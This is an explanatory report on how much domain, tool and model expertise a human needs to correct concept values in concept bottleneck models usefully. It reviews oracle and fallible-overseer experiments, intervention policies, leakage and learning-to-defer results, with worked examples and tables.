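# How much expertise an overseer needs to intervene usefully on a model's concepts

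## What it means to intervene on a concept, and what an overseer might need to know

A concept intervention is a change that a person makes to a named property inside an AI model to change the model's output. For example, a model checks a photograph of a Savannah sparrow for a short list of features, fails to detect the striped chest, and answers "Le Conte's sparrow", a different species. A person who sees the stripes clicks a box to set "striped chest" to present. The model then uses the corrected list to recompute its answer, "Savannah sparrow". This example comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which also tested such corrections with several hundred people.

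Whoever made that click needed to see the picture and know roughly what "striped" means, but didn't need to be able to tell the two sparrows apart. If the picture had been a knee X-ray and the feature a bone spur, the click would have required a radiologist, or at least someone who can tell a spur from a flaw in the image. Experts are scarce and expensive, so it matters a good deal how often the task requires one.

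In this report, a concept is a property that a person can name and a model can represent, such as "striped chest". The overseer is the person who specifies, checks or changes a model's concepts, though in some experiments another model fills this role.

### The concept bottleneck model

The sparrow model belongs to a family that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, named and studied systematically. It works in two stages. A first function, g, turns the input x (the photograph) into a list of concept values, and a second function, f, turns that list into the answer:

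concepts = g(x), answer = f(concepts)

The list is a bottleneck because f receives information about the photograph only through the list. One of Koh and colleagues' models uses 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to identify a bird as one of 200 species. Another grades the severity of knee arthritis from ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer, but the trained model needs only the picture.

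To intervene, the overseer overwrites one or more entries in the list and reruns f, but not g. The model's parameters stay the same, so it may well make the same mistake on the next striped sparrow. Marking a bone spur as absent changes a value inside the model and has no effect on the actual knee. Overwriting a concept can change the answer because the bottleneck makes f compute the answer from the list. If a model computed its concepts and its answer separately from the picture, changing the concepts would not affect the answer.

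A made-up model has three concepts, each with the value +1 if present and −1 if absent. The function f multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results; a positive total means Savannah and a negative one means Le Conte's. Bogani and colleagues used the same form for their answer stage, with six concepts. In the made-up example, the photograph again shows a Savannah sparrow, and the model has missed the striped chest and the white throat.

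| Concept | Weight | Model's value | True value | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +2.0 | −1 | +1 | −2.0 |
| White throat | +0.5 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.0 | −1 | −1 | +1.0 |

The total is −1.5, so the model answers Le Conte's. If the overseer corrects the striped chest, its contribution goes from −2.0 to +2.0, the total becomes +2.5, and the answer changes to Savannah. If the overseer corrects the white throat instead, the total rises only to −0.5 and the answer stays wrong. Both corrections are true and equally easy to see in the photograph, but the two concepts have different weights. Moving a concept from −1 to +1 raises the total by twice its weight, and the total had to rise by more than 1.5. In this model, the striped chest always determines the answer because its weight exceeds the other two put together. An overseer who knows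 this can ignore the throat, but a lifelong birdwatcher who doesn't know it might correct the throat first.

In real models, the first stage usually produces a degree of confidence, so a missed striped chest might have a value of −0.5 instead of −1. A click that sets it to +1 then changes the total by only one and a half times the weight. The sparrow interface shows the overseer only a blue or grey box, so two photographs with identical boxes can get different answers. Bogani and colleagues warned their participants of this.

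### Three kinds of expertise and five jobs

The birdwatcher's trouble with the throat suggests that "expert" is too broad a word. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to ranking users of machine learning on a single scale from novice to expert. They ask separately what a person knows about machine learning, the subject of the data, and the setting in which people use the system. They also note that people's needs change as they become familiar with a particular model.

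Three kinds of expertise matter for interventions. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, such as birds or dermatology. Tool expertise is knowledge of machine learning and of the explanation or steering tool in use. Model knowledge is knowledge of how this particular model uses its concepts, which people usually gain by trying the model out. A person can easily have one kind without the others. A dermatologist may have only domain expertise, and an hour of trying the model out may give a layperson some model knowledge without either of the other two.

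"Overseeing" is a blunt word too. It covers at least five jobs, which often fall to different people at different times.

Someone first has to choose the concepts, and deciding that the chest, the throat and the sides belong on the list mainly takes domain expertise. A list can also be too short. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles from a list without "scales". A list is complete if the picture adds almost no information about the answer once all the concept values are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists seldom meet this standard because it is hard to foresee every property a task will need. Developers sometimes ask a large language model to draft the list, but then whoever removes the bad suggestions needs the domain expertise.

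Next, someone has to label thousands of training pictures with the concepts each one shows. In the datasets that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists recorded the knee concepts, while each bird label came from a single crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds. Some crowdworkers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, can also label pictures from a written description of the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) treats naming the concepts and labelling the pictures as separate steps, so experts can write the vocabulary while a model does the labelling. The person in charge then needs tool expertise to choose the model and word the descriptions, and enough domain expertise to notice when the labels are wrong.

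The sparrow example involves correcting a value on one case, which is what most people mean by intervention. The overseer needs enough domain expertise to identify the concept, which may be very little. Koh and colleagues saw particular promise in tasks where people find the concept (wing colour) easier to identify than the answer (the exact species). An overseer can also intervene before the model makes a mistake. Espinosa Zarlenga describes a radiologist who tells the model at the outset, as a hint, that the X-ray shows bone spurs. To study corrections without recruiting people, researchers often use an oracle, a simulated overseer that always supplies the value recorded as true for a concept, even if the record is wrong.

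Someone must also choose which concept values to check. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, observe that such models may contain hundreds of concepts and that no one can be expected to verify them all, so in practice an overseer will inspect only a few. Choosing the right ones requires knowledge of the model that the birdwatcher lacked, namely which concepts strongly affect the model's output and which ones it tends to get wrong. Calculation can replace some of this knowledge. For the knee model, Koh and colleagues corrected each concept separately on held-out X-rays, ranked the concepts by how much each correction improved the grade, and then always intervened in that order. For the bird model, they picked groups of concepts at random.

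The overseer's last job is to decide which concepts the model should use, since even an accurate concept can be unwelcome. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades knee arthritis and relies on swelling. Swelling goes along with arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the grade. An overseer who cares only about accuracy will keep the concept, but one who worries that the link will fail in another hospital, where patients' knees swell for other reasons, may want to remove it. A link between a feature and the answer that holds in the training data but not in general is called a spurious correlation. Recognising one takes domain expertise, finding out that the model depends on it takes model knowledge, and removing it usually takes tool expertise. Some objections to a concept have nothing to do with accuracy. Suresh and colleagues include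 an understanding of redlining, the American practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, among the things a person might bring to a model, and a statistician or a banker may not have it.

### Two senses of "coarse"

If non-experts do any of these jobs, they will probably use rougher concepts than a specialist would choose. Researchers use "coarse" for two different kinds of roughness.

A concept can be coarse in meaning. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, contrast "contains vegetables" with "contains onions" and "contains carrots". The broad label is easier to collect, since a language model can supply it or a developer can group related classes. An overseer can correct a model at either level, but a broad correction conveys less. For example, "there are vegetables in this picture" doesn't establish whether the dish is onion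 soup. Loosely defined concepts such as "formal tone" are also coarse, because two careful people may apply them differently.

Concept labels can also be coarse, with one label covering a whole class of examples. Koh and colleagues resolved disagreements among crowdworkers by majority vote within each class. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. The knee labels, by contrast, describe individual X-rays. A class-level label may not match the picture the overseer sees. Bogani and colleagues note that a bird photographed from behind may carry the label "striped breast" although no breast is visible. If a person honestly reports seeing no stripes, a researcher who scores the answer against the label will count it as an error.

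A concept can be coarse in one sense but not the other. "Striped chest" is a fairly narrow concept that the bird dataset labels by species, while somebody could label the broader concept "contains vegetables" picture by picture. A finding that concepts coarse in one sense work well enough is therefore weak evidence about concepts coarse in the other.

### Leakage, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

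Leakage is information about the answer that a concept's value carries beyond the meaning of its name. Debole and colleagues illustrate it with a model that sorts photographs of celebrities by sex and whose concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. The model's degree of confidence in a concept can carry such information. Suppose that, whenever the chest is out of sight, a model gives "striped chest" the value −0.3 for Savannah sparrows and −0.9 for Le Conte's. Both values mean "no stripes", but f can use the difference to identify the species. An overseer who sets the value to −1 correctly records that the photograph shows no stripes, but also erases the information about species. Verghese and colleagues use the term "intervention harm" for cases where correcting a set of concepts to their true values raises the model's average error. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts information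 about other concepts as leakage, and argues that some leakage is benign, since a model with an incomplete list of concepts must get the missing information from somewhere. Because of leakage, an overseer who knows what a concept's name means may still be unable to predict what changing the concept will do.

Most language models have no bottleneck to edit, but they do have activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way from input to output. A steering vector is a direction added to those activations to make a concept stronger or weaker in the output. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks the method into three steps: pick a concept, compute its vector, and add the vector while the model generates text. The usual way to compute the vector is to run the model on contrasting texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. In the procedure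 that Robertson, Zhu and colleagues follow in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a person writes only a definition of the concept. A language model turns the definition into five pairs of contrasting prompts and a hundred questions, and the vector is the average of the 500 resulting differences. Specifying the concept therefore takes little more than a clear sentence, but someone still needs tool expertise to choose the layer and strength at which to add the vector. The vector is also specific to one model, as *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) notes, so what the overseer learns about good settings may not carry over to another. There is also no oracle in the ordinary sense, because no record exists of, for example, how formal a reply ought to be.

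With a sparse autoencoder, people identify the concepts after training, whereas a bottleneck model is trained to use concepts that people chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features. It is trained, without human labels, to reconstruct the original activations from as few of these features as possible. A person or another model then looks at what activates each feature and writes a description. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats such a description as a hypothesis that needs testing. It also distinguishes descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what the feature contributes to the output. An overseer who wants to edit a feature needs the second kind.

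### What "enough expertise" has to specify

Whether a non-expert with rough concepts is good enough depends on the job, the task, and what the non-expert is compared with.

The overseer's job matters because different jobs require very different knowledge. Someone who can mark a striped chest as present may not know whether the model should use chests. The task matters too, because domain expertise helps little when a concept is plain to see and a great deal when it is hard to spot, like a bone spur, and because some models respond to accurate corrections more reliably than others.

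Whether a layperson's corrections count as useful depends on what they are compared with, which is easy to overlook. A researcher can compare them with the same model left alone, with an expert's corrections, with an oracle's, or with the layperson working without a model. The same corrections can improve on the model alone and still fall short of an expert's. How good they need to be also depends on the consequences of error. A layperson who achieves half of an expert's improvement may be well worth using to sort bird photographs but unacceptable for reading X-rays.

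## Simulated corrections by an overseer who is never wrong

Most of the evidence that corrections help comes from experiments without human overseers. A researcher lets an oracle correct some of a trained model's concepts and measures how much the answers improve. These experiments are easy to run, and they set a rough upper limit on how much an overseer's corrections could help. If perfect corrections barely improve a model, the overseer's expertise hardly matters.

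### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues ran the experiments that later work builds on. Their knee dataset has 36,369 data points, each covering one knee of one patient at one visit. The model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3, and they measured its root mean square error, a kind of average error that gives large errors extra weight. The error was above 0.4 of a grade without corrections and fell to about 0.3 when the oracle supplied the correct values of just two concepts. An ordinary network that predicted the grade directly from the X-ray, and so had no concepts to correct, had an error of 0.441.

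Two concepts out of ten is very few, but the task is favourable because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. A few correct values therefore make the grade much easier to predict.

The bird model, with its 200 species and 112 attributes, needed more corrections. Koh and colleagues let the oracle answer by group, so that one query about the wing returned its colour and settled several yes-or-no attributes at once. Accuracy still rose substantially, but only after the oracle had corrected several groups. The order of the queries was random, so many of them probably had no bearing on the bird in question. The bottleneck models also misidentified between 20% and 24% of the birds before any correction, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, so the first few corrections only made up for the accuracy lost by having a bottleneck.

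### Why training decides what a correction is worth

Supplying the same true concept value can help one model a great deal and another not at all, depending on how the developers trained the two stages, g (picture to concepts) and f (concepts to answer). Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

In independent training, f learns from the recorded true concepts and never encounters g's guesses until the model is in use. In sequential training, developers fit g first and then fit f to g's guesses, mistakes included. In joint training, they fit both stages at once to minimise

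error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With a large λ, the concept values stay close to what their names mean. With a small one, g can bend them into whatever shape helps f get the answer right.

Suppose that g tends to give "striped chest" a value of 0.6 when there are stripes and 0.3 when there are none. A sequentially trained f learns to treat 0.6 as good evidence of stripes. If the overseer then enters 1, f receives a value that was rare or absent in its training, and its response is partly extrapolation. An independently trained f learned from clean values, so the correction resembles its training inputs and g's 0.6 does not. The knee results fit this account. The independent model did slightly worse than the other two without corrections (0.435 against 0.418), and best when the oracle replaced all ten concepts.

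Accurate corrections can make a jointly trained model worse. Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with λ = 0.01, so that an error in a concept counted for a hundredth of an equal error in the grade. The values this model learned for the named concepts no longer matched those concepts well. When the oracle replaced them with the true values, the error in the grade went up slightly. More radiological knowledge would not have helped an overseer here, because the problem was how f had learned to use the concept values.

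The jointly trained bird model, which also used λ = 0.01, did not improve with correction either, partly because its f took unbounded scores instead of probabilities. "Present" therefore had no obvious numerical value, and Koh and colleagues had to enter a score near the top of the range seen in training. When they rebuilt the model to pass probabilities to f, corrections worked better, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

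*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) later found the same pattern in medicine, using SkinCon, a set of skin images that dermatology experts had labelled with concepts. Corrections raised the average error of the sequential and joint models, whichever concepts the oracle corrected first. Even with independent training, correcting every concept left an error of around 29%, whereas on birds it brought the error to zero. Shin and colleagues suspect that the list of skin concepts is too limited. When they hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data, an error of about 13% remained after the oracle corrected the rest.

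In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) blame models' poor responses to corrections on a training objective that never exposes them to any. They therefore simulate corrections during training. The training program reveals some true concept values, then reveals more one at a time, and penalises a wrong answer at the end of this sequence more heavily than one at the start. Models trained this way answered more accurately after correction than earlier designs. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses leakage instead, by penalising surplus information in the concept values. On bird data, accuracy then rose with each additional group of concepts that the oracle corrected.

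Neither remedy helps an overseer who inherits a model without knowing how its developers trained it. The overseer also can't tell from the model's accuracy how much corrections will help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f of their knee model with a simpler linear one, accuracy before correction was similar but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain. Someone has to try corrections on the particular model to find out how well they work.

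### Handing the choice of concept to the machine

Researchers have mostly dealt with the birdwatcher's problem of not knowing which concept to correct first by having a program, called an intervention policy, pick the next concept. The overseer only supplies that concept's value.

Shin and colleagues tested a very simple policy in which the program picks the concept the model is least certain about, meaning the one with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. On bird photographs, this halved the error after 12 corrections, while choosing concepts at random took 43 corrections to do the same. For the same total number of corrections, concentrating on the difficult photographs worked better than giving every photograph an equal share.

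Uncertainty alone can send the overseer after a detail that makes no difference to the answer. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore score each concept on three things:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence on the answer − γ × cost of asking

They tune the weights α, β and γ on held-out examples, and the program recalculates the scores after every reply. With five queries per picture, this policy gained 5–10% in accuracy over competing methods on birds, knee X-rays and chest X-rays. Chauhan and colleagues also ran a policy that looks up the right answer and picks whichever concept moves the model furthest towards it, and this did noticeably better on all three datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that a concept with a large expected effect on the answer may just as well push the model towards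 the wrong species. They train their own policy to imitate the one that looks up the answer.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) is the paper most directly aimed at non-experts, specifically people in high-pressure settings who lack full domain experience. Its method copies f into a few shallow decision trees and uses the branches an example follows to rank small combinations of concepts for checking. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, correcting seven combinations matched what a linear f achieved after thirty. However, each combination can contain up to three concepts, so checking seven may mean checking about twenty values. The copy is also a little less accurate than the original before any correction (47.9% against 51.8%).

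One example shows how little the overseer may need to know. A model gave a restaurant review five stars instead of four because it relied heavily on "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. A person can notice that omission without any expertise in restaurants. The program listed this concept among three to check, and one round of correction produced the right rating. Three doctoral students in statistics or computer science supplied the true values for this part of the study.

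These policies replace some model knowledge but no domain expertise, since someone still has to know whether the selected concept is present.

### Letting one correction do the work of several

In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting "white wing" doesn't change "white belly", although birds with one often have the other. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) add a small network that learns from the training labels which concepts go together. After each correction, it revises only the concepts the overseer hasn't set. The program then uses the revised values to pick the next concept. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) builds the links into the bottleneck itself, as a probability distribution over all the concepts together. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes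 the policy that picks a concept from the strategy that updates the values.

| Method | Data and target | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain concept first (Shin and colleagues) | Birds: halve the error in the answer | 43 concepts | 12 concepts |
| Most uncertain group first (Shin and colleagues) | Birds: halve the error in the answer | 11 groups | 7 groups |
| Realignment (Singhi and colleagues) | Birds: cut the error in the concepts tenfold | 23 groups | 11 groups |
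| Realignment (Singhi and colleagues) | Birds: 93.9% of answers right | 24 groups | 16 groups |
| Realignment (Singhi and colleagues) | Animals: cut the error in the concepts tenfold | over 60 concepts | 16 concepts |
| Realignment (Singhi and colleagues) | Animals: 98% of answers right | 19 concepts | 12 concepts |

Singhi and colleagues report that the list of animal concepts becomes accurate with over 70% fewer corrections. For the model's answers, which are what most users care about, the reduction is closer to a third. Sixteen groups of bird attributes are still a lot for anyone to correct for a single photograph.

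Realignment also gives the overseer a reason to follow the program's suggested order of corrections. When Singhi and colleagues trained the network on corrections made in order of uncertainty and then tested it with corrections made in random order, it did worse than a network trained on random-order corrections. An overseer who ignores the suggestions and fixes whatever looks wrong may therefore benefit less from realignment.

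### Robots with a known rule

Much of this evidence comes from the same few thousand bird photographs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, 72 of which used the bird dataset. Real photographs also make it hard to tell whether a disappointing result comes from the model, a gap in the concept list or bad labels. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore drew cartoon robots of two invented kinds, Glorps and Drents, and wrote the rule that separates them by features such as head shape, feet and knees. The pictures were so small that the model could detect knees no better than chance.

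An ordinary network identified 88% of the robots correctly. The table gives the accuracy of a standard bottleneck model with each of three concept lists when an oracle supplied the true concept values. A policy skipped robots when a correction was unlikely to change the model's answer, so "all concepts" means all the concepts of the remaining robots.

| Concept list | No corrections | Up to one concept | All concepts |
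|---|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts from the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Twelve concepts a person might list after seeing the training robots | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| The same twelve, labelled by a vision-language model | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |

With the right list of concepts, one well-chosen correction per robot gave almost all the improvement that correction could give, and made the model outperform the ordinary network. The knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. An overseer with a sharper picture of the robot could make that correction without being able to tell a Glorp from a Drent.

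For feet, the second list names only the six shapes that appeared in training, although the true rule depends on whether the feet are pointy or flat. Four in ten test robots had feet of some other shape. With every listed concept correct, the model identified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the rest, and it never matched the ordinary network. Three designs that were more elaborate, and used extra information from the picture to produce the answer, didn't beat that network either. An overseer can't correct a concept that isn't on the list, so the expertise that mattered here was the list writer's.

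With the third list, correcting concepts to their true values sharply lowered accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the models' concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. This changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse, yet accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The models had been relying on leakage in the unrounded numbers, and any correction erased it, whether or not the correction was true. The same problem appeared with real images of skin lesions when a vision-language model had supplied the training labels. Correcting one concept lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 62.4%. When the dataset's seven concepts came from clinicians instead, correcting all of them raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%.

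A change to the model that seems sensible can also take away the benefit of correction. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who notices that both kinds of robot have knees and that the model can't detect them. The practitioner therefore stops the model from counting knees as evidence against a Glorp. This made the model ignore knees. Accuracy before correction went up, so the decision would have looked right. But correcting every concept now added only one or two points instead of about eight, because the model no longer used the value that an overseer could most usefully supply.

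Their second task, checking Sudoku boards, takes the overseer's time into account. The model has to be right on 99% of the boards it handles and passes the rest to a person, who can verify individual rows, columns and blocks instead of the whole board. After subtracting the effort of these checks, the standard model saved 79.8% of the work with no checks and 81.9% with up to three per board. With unlimited checks it saved 74.5%, though the results varied widely between runs. After the first few checks, more correct information was no longer clearly worth the effort of supplying it.

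### Where the oracle gets its answers

An oracle experiment can show how much correct information a model needs and in what order, but not who could supply it, because the oracle reads it from a file. In the knee study, the information in that file came mostly from one radiologist at a time. Eight of the ten concepts had a single reader. Only the two that describe narrowing of the joint space had a second reader, with a third for certain disagreements. Koh and colleagues found this encouraging because it hints that one radiologist working with the model could outperform either alone, but they add that only careful studies with people could establish it. The result offers no such hint about a nurse or a layperson.

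The project that collected the knee X-rays assessed those eight concepts only in patients who had at least one knee graded as arthritic at some visit. The researchers entered zero for everyone else. The oracle's "no bone spur" for these patients therefore follows from their low grades, which the model is supposed to predict, so the corrections may look more effective than they would be in a clinic.

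The bird oracle has a particular advantage because its answers describe the species, not the individual photograph. Chauhan and colleagues show two cases where their policy passed over clearly visible features and selected the colour under a shaded tail or the shape of closed wings. These choices are sensible, since the model gains most from being told about features on which the picture gives little information. But a person looking at the same picture may be no better placed to answer, so a policy that chooses the most informative concept can easily choose one that the overseer can't see.

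Koh and colleagues, and others after them, set concepts to zero when the photograph didn't show them. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which the model already had every concept right, so correcting the concepts should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level, because zero stands for "absent" and a black wing is still black when it is out of view. An overseer can avoid this mistake without knowing anything about birds if someone has explained that "not visible" and "absent" must be recorded differently.

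Chauhan and colleagues came closest to including the overseer's expertise in a simulation. After consulting specialists, they gave each chest X-ray concept a cost of 1, 3 or 10 according to how hard it is to label. They say a non-expert can easily recognise a fracture or a support device, while an enlarged heart requires a nurse or a physician and some of the other concepts require a radiologist. Their policy took these costs into account and performed better at the same total cost than a version that ignored the differences. The oracle still answered every query correctly, regardless of the concept's cost.

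## Simulated corrections by an overseer who makes mistakes

Unlike an oracle, a real overseer misses some of the model's mistakes and changes some values that were correct. When the model is accurate, these wrong changes cause more harm than the missed mistakes, because nearly every value the overseer looks at is already correct.

### When a fallible correction helps

The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no concept right with probability a. An overseer checks every value, flips wrong values at rate h and flips right values at rate f. Of all the values, a share (1 − a)h goes from wrong to right and a share af goes from right to wrong, so

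change in concept accuracy = (1 − a)h − af

The change is positive only if

a < h / (h + f)

If the model's accuracy is above this break-even point, the overseer introduces more errors than they correct. For example, a hypothetical careful overseer who flips 60% of wrong values and 2% of right ones has a break-even point of 0.60/0.62, or about 97%. A careless one who flips 80% of wrong values and 20% of right ones has a break-even point of 80%.

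| Model's accuracy on the concept | After the careful overseer | After the careless overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.6% | 80% |
| 90% | 94.2% | 80% |
| 99% | 97.6% | 80% |

The careless overseer catches more of the model's mistakes than the careful one, but still lowers the accuracy of a 90% accurate model by ten percentage points. The last column stays at 80% because this overseer ends up with the right value that often, whatever the model's value was. The same thing happens when someone fills in the list without looking at the model's values. Such an overseer helps only if they are more accurate than the model.

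An overseer may have to be very selective to avoid making a model's concept values less accurate. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a standard bird model that got 96.5% of its concept values right, although it identified only 74.3% of the birds. To keep the concept values as accurate as they were, an overseer would have to flip wrong values at about 28 times the rate of right ones. People do distinguish right concepts from wrong ones to some extent. In the experiment by Bogani and colleagues, the odds that a participant intervened were about a fifth as high when the model's concepts were right as when they were wrong.

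The overseer needs less expertise when checking only doubtful values, since a is the model's accuracy on the values that the overseer checks. A policy that picks the least certain values can bring a down towards 50%, where even the careless overseer's corrections clearly help. However, h and f may also get worse if those concepts are hard for a person to see.

A correction's effect on the answer also depends on how heavily the model weighs the concept. In the hypothetical sparrow model from the first section, no correction to the throat concept can offset a mistaken flip of the striped-chest concept. An overseer could therefore raise the average accuracy of the concepts and still lower the accuracy of the answers.

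A model that relies more on its concepts is more exposed to mistakes about them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares designs that let different amounts of information reach the answer without passing through the named concepts. Designs that let less information bypass the concepts gained more when the concepts were set to correct values and lost more when every value was wrong. A developer who expects unreliable overseers may therefore have reason to prefer a model that responds less to any overseer's corrections.

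A few mistakes by an overseer may do little harm. Park and colleagues deliberately entered wrong values for randomly chosen concepts, and a small number of these errors reduced the accuracy of their bird and animal models only slightly. Models trained on noisy concept labels lost much more accuracy.

### Overseers who are unsure

A person who can't see the chest clearly may want to enter "probably striped" instead of yes or no. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to study such corrections. Its overseers enter a probability for each concept.

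The first task has a controllable level of uncertainty. Each example consists of ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one. The concepts are the ten digits, and the answer is the number of ones. The simulated overseer enters a random number between 0 and δ for a true zero, and between 1 − δ and 1 for a true one. The images change to match, so a zero with the value 0.3 is a blend of 70% zero and 30% one. When δ is 0, the overseer always enters the correct value, and when δ is 1, the values carry no information.

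Collins and colleagues tested standard bottleneck models and concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value. Corrections helped both much less when the overseer was uncertain, even at low δ, and the drop for the embedding models was particularly sharp at δ = 0.6. When δ is below 0.5, every value the overseer enters is on the correct side of one half, so rounding those values to yes or no would have given the same corrections as an oracle. Some of the drop may come from the blended images, but it seems that expressing real uncertainty can do damage in a model trained only on zeros and ones.

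Training on uncertain labels reduced the damage. When Collins and colleagues corrected half the digits with δ at 0.4 or 0.6, embedding models trained at a δ of 0.2 or 0.4 did better than those trained on certain labels. Too much uncertainty in training made the models worse. When the concept list was incomplete, with training labels for only half the digits, corrections lowered the accuracy of the standard bottleneck model, and uncertainty lowered it further.

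On chest X-rays, the model had to decide from 13 concepts whether the image was free of abnormal findings. Simulated uncertainty again reduced the value of corrections. But the dataset itself marks about 5% of its labels as "uncertain", and entering a value above zero for these labels worked better than entering zero, because the model could then distinguish "uncertain" from "absent".

Collins and colleagues collected real people's judgements of birds in a dataset called CUB-S. They recruited 89 participants online, and each described two photographs on all 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape, giving 4,984 judgements. Participants ticked the options they found plausible and dragged a bar to set the probability of each. The models had misidentified about half the photographs, so the test was harder than usual.

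Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that things they rated 70% likely were true about 70% of the time, but a few were very poorly calibrated. Calibration looks better than it otherwise would because many of the ratings were easy zeros for rare colours such as purple. On average, people set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, often rounding to 0% or 100%.

The models had difficulty using these judgements. Collins and colleagues tested them with a policy that looks up the right answer before picking a concept, and also let it see the person's replies in advance. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then fell as the last concepts were added. The same participants gave some answers that helped the model and others that misled it. The colour of the upperparts was among the concepts the policy tended to pick last. Training on uncertain labels again recovered only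 some of the lost accuracy.

Even a simple confidence scale requires decisions from someone with tool expertise. The original bird dataset records whether each annotator was "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right, and someone has to convert those words into numbers for the model. Accuracy sometimes changed dramatically depending on the number Collins and colleagues chose for "probably". They also had to decide which options the doubt applied to. A person unsure whether a bill is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded, and spreading the doubt over every shape did substantial harm.

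### Learning when to defer to the overseer

In the experiments so far, the overseer or a separate policy picks the concepts to correct. Learning to defer instead trains the model to hand over cases when a particular person is more likely to be right. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to each concept separately.

For a yes-or-no concept, the first stage scores three options: present, absent and defer. If "defer" scores highest, the human supplies the value, which goes on the list unchanged. Otherwise the model's own value goes on the list. The second stage computes the final answer from this list. It can also defer, and then the human supplies the final answer.

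The loss that training should minimise has one entry for each concept and one for the answer:

- if the model answers, 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong;
- if the model defers, λ when the human is right and λ + 1 when the human is wrong.

Here λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the cost of asking. Suppose the model would be right with probability a and the human with probability p. Answering then costs 1 − a on average and deferring costs λ + 1 − p, so deferring pays only if

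p − a > λ

This is the break-even rule for an overseer who answers without looking at the model's value, plus a charge for the overseer's time.

A count of mistakes gives the training program no slope to follow, so Pugnana and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss. For a yes-or-no concept it is

Ψ(true value) + (1 − λ) × [human right] × Ψ(defer) + λ × [human wrong] × (Ψ(present) + Ψ(absent))

In the simplest version, Ψ of an option is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a low Ψ means a high probability. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not. The first term pushes the model towards the true value. The second pushes it towards deferring on examples where the human was right, and the third pushes it away from deferring where the human was wrong. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising this loss also minimises the original one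 if developers train the two stages independently and the concept predictors share no parameters.

The formula requires a record of the human's answers alongside the true ones, so someone has to test the overseer, or someone similar, before the model can allow for the overseer's mistakes.

Pugnana and colleagues used an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples and simulated humans who were right about each concept 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. The table gives the results for a version of the model that could defer concepts to the human, but not the final answer.

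| Human's accuracy | Cost of asking (λ) | Concepts deferred | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 90.9% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 77% | 99.6% | 91.9% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 16% | 89.3% | 83.5% |
| 80% | 0 | 58% | 87.9% | 82.1% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 21% | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| 60% | 0 | 3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 60% | 0.1 | under 1% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
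| 60% | 0.3 | 0% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

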